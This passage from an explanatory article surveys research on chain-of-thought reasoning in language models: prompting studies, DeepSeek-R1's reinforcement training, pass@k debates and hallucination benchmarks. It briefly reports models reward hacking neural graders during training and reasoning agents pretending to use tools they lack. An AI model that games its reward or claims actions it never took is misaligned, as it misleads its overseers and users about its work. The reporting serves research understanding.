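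| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On a smaller set of 440 problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly. This is weaker evidence than the results from prompted models, where the same network answered with and without written reasoning, because o1-preview and GPT-4o are different models and nobody could switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

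Writing out steps also made all six vision models worse at picking out a face from a line-up in which everyone fitted the same verbal description. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, the steps slowed their learning, and one model needed 331% more rounds of practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that language works well for general rules but poorly for fine visual detail or irregular patterns. Once a model has written down a wrong rule, that rule is also in its context when it answers.

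The other three effects did not carry over to models so simply. Explaining how two statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing a contradiction, but models generally improved, probably because they know more formal logic than most people. Written steps also helped models weigh long lists of features, a task that overloads human memory. Written steps made little difference on a question about tilting glasses of water. Human failures are therefore a useful hint about where chains of thought may do harm, provided that models share the cause of the failure.

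### When models write the steps anyway

These comparisons become harder to make once a model reasons without being asked. In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how much it still helps to tell a model to think step by step. In non-reasoning models, the instruction usually raised average accuracy a little, but made answers less consistent and led to some errors on questions the models would otherwise have got right. Many of these models already wrote steps by default, so the instruction changed little for them. Reasoning models gained almost nothing and took longer to answer.

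When a model writes steps with or without being told to, the test measures only the effect of the instruction. This finding therefore doesn't show that written steps had stopped mattering. Measuring the effect of the steps themselves requires a condition in which the model answers at once, as in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, and some of the newest models don't offer one.

Reasoning still helps on some tasks and hurts on others, even in models that do it without being prompted. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped when a model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark to what the speaker wanted. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*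 (2026) found that, on questions about what other people know and believe, reasoning models often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for a way to justify one. They did this less when they had to reach an answer before matching it to the options. Longer chains also went with more failures, perhaps partly because hard questions produce both.

### Is the reasoning a "mirage"?

A more radical objection is that chains of thought only copy the appearance of reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down when a problem departs from those patterns. In their opening example, Google's Gemini was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It correctly said that 1776 is divisible by 4 and is therefore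 a leap year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that the chain is constrained imitation.

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows exactly what was in its training data, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own small models on data they controlled. Their main model had four layers and learned two operations on four-letter strings. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which would turn APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, which would give EAPPL. The model learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string.

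The model was right 100% of the time on combinations of operations it had seen in training, but 0.01% of the time on new combinations of the same operations. It also failed on strings of three or five letters, where it tended to add or drop letters to get back to four, and a single meaningless token in the question could cause errors. Further training on the new cases, using a few parts in ten thousand of the data, quickly fixed the failures.

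Zhao and colleagues support this with a formula:

> test error ≤ training error + Λ × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here Δ measures how far the test problems are from the training problems, and Λ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and this bound rises with Δ. It doesn't show that the error itself must rise, and it isn't specific to chains of thought, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

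In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke replies that the letter puzzles involve no reasoning. A reasoning model considers several approaches and often writes something like "wait" before changing course, whereas each letter puzzle has one fixed procedure. This is a fair complaint about the paper's title, but it is weaker against the findings. Sprague and colleagues found most of the benefit of prompted steps in carrying out fixed procedures, and a model that cannot apply two familiar operations in a new order has failed to carry one out.

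Goedecke also objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The revised paper partly answers this by reporting similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning on the letter puzzles. But those two larger models had learned the puzzles from the same narrow data, so their failures may reflect narrow training more than what a model can do with everything else it has learned. Finally, Goedecke objects that people also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own field, and the paper never compares models with people.

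Other small models have gone beyond their training data. Feng and colleagues' models handled longer problems than those they had trained on, and Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models made progress on longer sums. The model in *Why think step by step?* correctly related variables it had never seen together by combining relationships it had seen. That result depends entirely on the training data, as the "mirage" argument would predict, but the model still reached conclusions that the data did not contain. How far a chain can go beyond familiar examples therefore seems to depend on the task and how the model was trained, so failure on one puzzle isn't enough to establish a general limit.

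The claim is also difficult to test on commercial models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a question is from the training data, which the companies keep secret. Without an independent measure of that distance, anyone can attribute a success to a familiar problem and a failure to an unfamiliar one.

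## 2024–2026: Training models to reason before they answer

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned to do. In 2021 Nye and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to reward a model when its scratchpad led to a correct answer. OpenAI released o1, a model trained in broadly this way, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 problems, OpenAI reported an average score of 74% for o1 and 12% for its older model GPT-4o. o1 also scored higher than experts with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry questions.

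OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time to think about each question. Developers could now improve accuracy by letting a model think longer before it answered, whereas previously they had mostly done so by training bigger models on more text.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, so outsiders had to guess. *o1 a technical primer* argues that training made o1 better at searching inside a single chain of thought, where it can propose an idea, test it and drop it. On this account, o1 runs no separate search program. *OpenAI o1 results*, by ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle benchmark, adds that o1 makes fewer mistakes when its training data covered similar sequences of steps. Much of the guessing ended in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with a detailed account of its training.

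### A reward that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes two models. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. DeepSeek trained the simpler model, R1-Zero, further with reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers used a short template to instruct R1-Zero to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They gave it no examples of good reasoning. A program scored each attempt by comparing a maths answer with the known answer or running code against tests. R1-Zero also received a reward for using the markers correctly. The researchers avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

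The model writes a group of attempts at each question, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares them with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

> *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. If we ignore the format reward, the right ones get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

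> Each right attempt: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
>
> Each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training step then adjusts the network to make the text of the two right attempts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely. The method caps how far one step can shift these probabilities and penalizes drifting too far from a recent copy of the model.

A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Useful training problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

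The standard alternative, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well a partial answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. But when only the outcome is rewarded, GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. A useless step in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem, and a sound step in a wrong attempt gets −0.58.

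### Checking and backtracking

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 attempts at each question. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts brought it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew throughout training, reaching hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. When the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and chain length jumped.

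The model also began to check its work and try other approaches. On an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides, rearranged, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its chains of thought.

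Nobody had told the model to check its work, but the reward partly explains why it did. Attempts in which the model catches a mistake end in the right answer more often than those in which it carries on, so over many groups, attempts that include checking tend to receive positive advantages.

The habit may not have been new. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training data included a lot of worked maths and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled other base models thousands of times on hard AIME problems and found long chains of thought with similar reflection, even though these models had had no reinforcement learning. Passages acknowledging a mistake were probably rare in the base model, and training made them routine.

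### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages and tested it after each.

| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
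| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational chains | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on selected reasoning and on general material such as writing | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

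The small set of readable chains left the stage 1 model 19 points behind R1-Zero on the AIME, and the next round of reinforcement learning closed most of that gap. For stage 3, DeepSeek had the model write many solutions and kept the best, which produced about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last stage used neural networks to judge helpfulness and safety, since no program can check those. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

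In a separate test, the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output more readable for people. The finished R1 also scored below R1-Zero on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and on a Chinese school maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The two models differ in several ways, so readability may not explain all of the gap.

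Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a reliable checker, which tasks such as writing don't have. Models that improved at maths also did not always become more factually accurate. OpenAI found that o3, the successor to o1, made more false claims about people than o1 did.

### Ways to spend computation on an answer

After training, users can still make a model more accurate by letting it compute for longer. The simplest way is to have it write a single longer chain of thought, but this takes time because the model has to write the steps in order.

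Parallel chains finish sooner, but one attempt can't build on another, and the final answer has to be chosen from among them. OpenAI's AIME results for o1 show how much the method of choosing matters. The model scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model picked from 1,000 attempts.

Voting stops improving accuracy after fairly few samples. In an example from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), voting raised the accuracy of Google's Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition maths problems, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will never win a vote, but a good enough checker can still find it.

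A second model, called a verifier, can also score solutions before they are finished, which is known as search with a verifier. For example, the first model might write 16 possible opening steps, and the verifier keeps the four with the highest scores. The first model then writes four continuations of each, making 16 candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This directs computation to promising beginnings, provided the verifier scores them accurately.

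Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, found that the best way to use extra computation to answer a question depends on how hard the question is for the model. Revising one draft several times tended to work well on easier questions, while harder ones needed more parallel attempts or search. Matching the method to the difficulty was more than four times as compute-efficient as always sampling many full answers and keeping the best-scored one. With the same total computation, a small model could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems it already solved some of the time, and extra attempts helped little on the hardest problems.

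Later comparisons mostly support this. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a standard maths test. The 1 billion figure excludes the verifier, which contributes its own knowledge. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no method was always best. However, the best result for each type of model kept rising with the compute budget.

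### New ability or better aim?

If a base model already gets a problem right once in a hundred attempts, training that raises this to sixty in a hundred is very useful, but it is hard to say that the model has gained an ability. Researchers have argued over this since 2025, mostly by way of a measure called pass@*k*. A model makes *k* attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

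> pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After training, it solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B never. Its average score on a single attempt, pass@1, rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem (pass@100), the base model scores 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, while the trained model scores 50%. Training has made the model much better for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can make a hundred attempts and recognise a correct answer.

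Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on maths, code and problems with images, and found this pattern in almost every comparison. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. As one training run progressed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

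Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success over hundreds of tries. The result was the same for code, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass every test. For maths, the researchers read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and found that the base model was likely to produce similar solutions.

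The gap arises partly because training makes a model's attempts more alike, but increasing the randomness of the trained models' outputs closed only some of it. In contrast, a small model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its chains beat its base model at every *k* tested, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher.

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 study by Nvidia researchers who suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and periodically reset the reference copy that training kept the model close to. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed however many times it tried. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests, where it was already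 strong, pass@*k* at large *k* stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examined the question using artificial problems and full control over what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of the model's ability. This is consistent with the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned progression of training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

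Yue and colleagues' evidence is strong for the training runs they studied, but they left open whether much larger runs would turn out differently. ProRL shows that their result doesn't always hold. Neither side has tested the leading commercial models, whose companies don't release the base versions. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also means little when the number of attempts is very large, since random typing would eventually produce any proof. A base model that needs a billion attempts at a problem can't solve it in practice, so training that cuts the number to ten has in effect added an ability.

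### Problem-solving in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's original curve showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

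These are mostly software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's earlier tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The steep early rise in the time horizon may somewhat overstate the models' progress, but this doesn't account for the later rise.

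Progress has been quickest where a program can check the answer, as one would expect if reinforcement learning is driving it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures on which progress sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

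Progress also looks slower on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. His criticism is of how forecasters have used the curve, and it is compatible with METR's measurements on its own tasks.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

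The best-documented extreme case is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been open for about 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by showing that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

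The proof surely required reasoning, but very long reasoning was probably not the only thing that made it possible. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, well ahead of GPT-6 Astra, worked at once as agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the web. They found the proof after 88 hours, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

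People steered the search as well. OpenAI's researchers began after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some to prove and some to disprove. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that result. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. They also switched to a model with more training partway through.

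The rumour concerned work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using OpenAI's tools for their own research. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI has not published runs that would show how much each part of the system contributed, such as runs of the same model working alone, without code, or without the web. It also has not said how many of the 130 billion tokens were private reasoning and how many were messages or programs. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent's message helps the other agents much as a written step helps a single model, by making a result available to later computation. Lean was a perfect checker of the finished proof, so the agents could make any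 number of false starts without accepting a wrong proof. In the terms of the pass@*k* dispute, this made a very large *k* worthwhile.

R1-Zero gives a cleaner measure of what written reasoning can do alone. It had no search engine, calculator or other agents, yet its AIME score with one chain per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain reflects both a better-trained network and longer chains, and DeepSeek didn't test the trained network with its reasoning switched off. Voting among parallel attempts added less than nine points, so most of the gain on these competition problems came without it. That may not be true for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years.

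In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) estimates that the tokens for all the problems in OpenAI's September effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced ten much cheaper results, each using under $2,000 of tokens, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

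## 2025–2026: Whether reasoning models invent fewer facts

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people, and o4-mini on 48%. The older o1 hallucinated on only 16%. The figures appeared in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. They run against the expectation that a model that checks its own working should catch some invented facts as well as bad arithmetic.

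| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world. It said o3 made both more true claims and more false ones because the model "tends to make more claims overall", but added that the cause needed more research.

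The figures support part of this explanation. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every hundred questions, o3 therefore answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A larger share of its answers was also wrong, 36% against 25% for o1, but that may only be because the extra questions were harder.

All three models reason, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning causes hallucination. Willison (2025) also noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA, and was unsure that the result deserved dozens of headlines. A better test compares the same model with and without reasoning, and separates errors that have little in common, such as misremembering a fact, adding something to a document that the user supplied, answering a question that has no answer, or claiming to have used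 a tool the model doesn't have. In the open-weight models that researchers have compared this way, reasoning sometimes helps a little with memory, but it tends to make models worse at handling unanswerable questions and missing tools.

### Facts from memory

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same or closely related models. The models had to answer questions from memory. These came from TriviaQA, a large quiz collection, and SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4.

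| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA, without → with reasoning | TriviaQA, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long chains, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Same | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
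| Same | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.1 8B → version distilled from R1 | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Same | Llama 3.3 70B → version distilled from R1 | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

The result depended on how the developer had trained the model to reason. All four reasoning models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning beat their counterparts on both tests. Models trained with only one of these methods mostly did worse.

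Yao and colleagues found two patterns in the reasoning models' wrong answers that help explain this. In the first, the model repeats a flawed thought. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, a model trained only with reinforcement learning wrote the same invented line over and over until it ran out of space. It repeated itself like this in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6% for a model that had both kinds of training. In the second, rarer pattern, the model's answer contradicts its chain. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model reached the test's reference answer, Freddie Keppard, in its chain but gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

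These scores count only correct answers, so a chain that never ends, a confident falsehood and "I don't know" all score zero. The collapse of MiMo-7B on TriviaQA is therefore not necessarily a rise in hallucination. Yao and colleagues also used models that others had trained, of different sizes and on different data, so the training method may not explain all of the pattern. The best-controlled comparison uses Qwen3-32B, a single network whose users can turn reasoning on or off. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4 points on TriviaQA.

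*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of about the same size from step-by-step prompting. When answers had to match the reference text, the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA. When answers with a similar meaning also counted as correct, the PopQA gain grew to 17 points and the TriviaQA gain disappeared, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the scoring.

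Small gains are to be expected if reasoning can only use what a model has already learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, will lead it to produce some false facts even if the training data contains none. A birthday, for example, can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model can know it only if it has seen it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays after this stage. A longer chain of thought can't work out a birthday the model never learned, so the model has to look it up. The ReAct prompts of 2022 did so well at avoiding invented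 facts because they let the model search Wikipedia.

Reasoning can correct other false answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought, checked each letter and correctly counted one D. Many factual questions fall somewhere between the birthday question and the letter count. Writing down one known fact can help a model reach another, as with the climate of France's capital.

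### When the text leaves something out

Users often supply the facts themselves, as when they ask for a summary of a contract. A hallucination is then a statement that the document does not support. There is little controlled evidence on whether reasoning makes such statements more or less common. Cheng and colleagues had models summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and scored how close each summary was in meaning to a reference summary. With a step-by-step prompt, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.8 to 91.1, while that of a small model distilled from R1 rose from 91.3 to 92.4. A summary can closely resemble the reference and still contain an invented figure, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the models added unsupported statements.

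Maths problems with a missing condition are a more direct test, because a model can only answer them by making something up. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The rewritten version leaves out the fact that the numbers start at 1. A model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and concluded that the missing one was 37.

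Shi and colleagues tested four small open models before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems. Each test problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and all four models became less likely to follow that instruction after training. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

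They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining them. The same Qwen model's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. Its accuracy on the solvable problems of GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems was 50% instead of 57%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. When half the training problems were unanswerable, a Llama model's average accuracy on solvable ones was 25%, compared with 36% when none were.

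The retrained Qwen model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. They may be right, but all the answerable questions in their tests were maths problems, so the tests don't rule out that the model had also started to decline factual questions it could have answered.

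Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested models on a much wider range of questions that they shouldn't answer directly. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One is how much prednisone to give a dog with a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal opinion. A model also counts as abstaining if it asks for the missing detail or points out the false premise.

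The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. They often filled in the missing information themselves.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the amount of reasoning mattered by cutting off the chains of one model, s1.1, after 512 to 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often in one set of maths problems and less often in another. A model distilled from R1 showed the same trend, but varying o1's reasoning effort setting gave mixed results. Current models may write tens of thousands of tokens, and the trend may not continue at that length.

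Reasoning models often noted in their chains that something was missing, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern inside the network, where models registered that a problem had no solution but did not decline to solve it. On this evidence, much of the problem is that models do not act on their doubts. Reading the chain only partly helps, because models such as s1.1 have learned to write "Wait" and criticise themselves on ordinary questions too. When Kirichenko and colleagues also counted doubts in the chain as abstentions, they got more false alarms. Describing in the instructions when a model should not answer was simpler, and it increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

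### Tools that aren't there

An agent can also invent an action. For example, a model with no clock or search engine might answer a question about the current time in a village as if it had looked the time up. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 296 tools and requests that only those tools could fulfil. In one version of the test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Either way, the right response is to admit that it can't do the task. A second model counted a hallucination whenever the first made up a tool or tried to use the irrelevant tool.

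| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Same, after training to use tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Same, after training to reason and then use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

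Qwen3-32B was also tested on the memory tests of Yao and colleagues. With reasoning on, the same model recalled slightly more facts and invented slightly more tools. Its rate of tool hallucination rose from 5.1% to 8.8%, or about 11 more hallucinations in 296 requests. The effect on Qwen3-8B was much larger when it was given an irrelevant tool.

The last three rows of the table come from an experiment in which Yin and colleagues trained one model in two ways, with the same data and the same reward. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before using a tool, and it invented tools in 90.2% of requests where none were available. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, is associated with the increase. But the version that reasoned also learned the task better, scoring 0.45 on a test of tool use against 0.28 for the other. It may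 have invented more tools partly because it had learned more thoroughly that using them earns a reward. Tool training can't be the whole explanation, because hallucinations also rose steadily when the researchers trained a model only on GSM8K's maths problems.

Telling the model not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the figure only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the score for tool use also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers had tried to prevent this loss by including pairs in which the right tool was available and the model should use it.

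### Why guessing pays

Ordinary training with checkable rewards gives "I don't know" a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never earns a model less than admitting it doesn't know. In the earlier GRPO example, "I don't know" and a wrong answer would both have had an advantage of −0.58.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. If it guesses September 10, it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, but it gets nothing if it admits that it doesn't know. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

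The proposed solution is to take away points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level chosen by the people who run the test. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points if it answers. This is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

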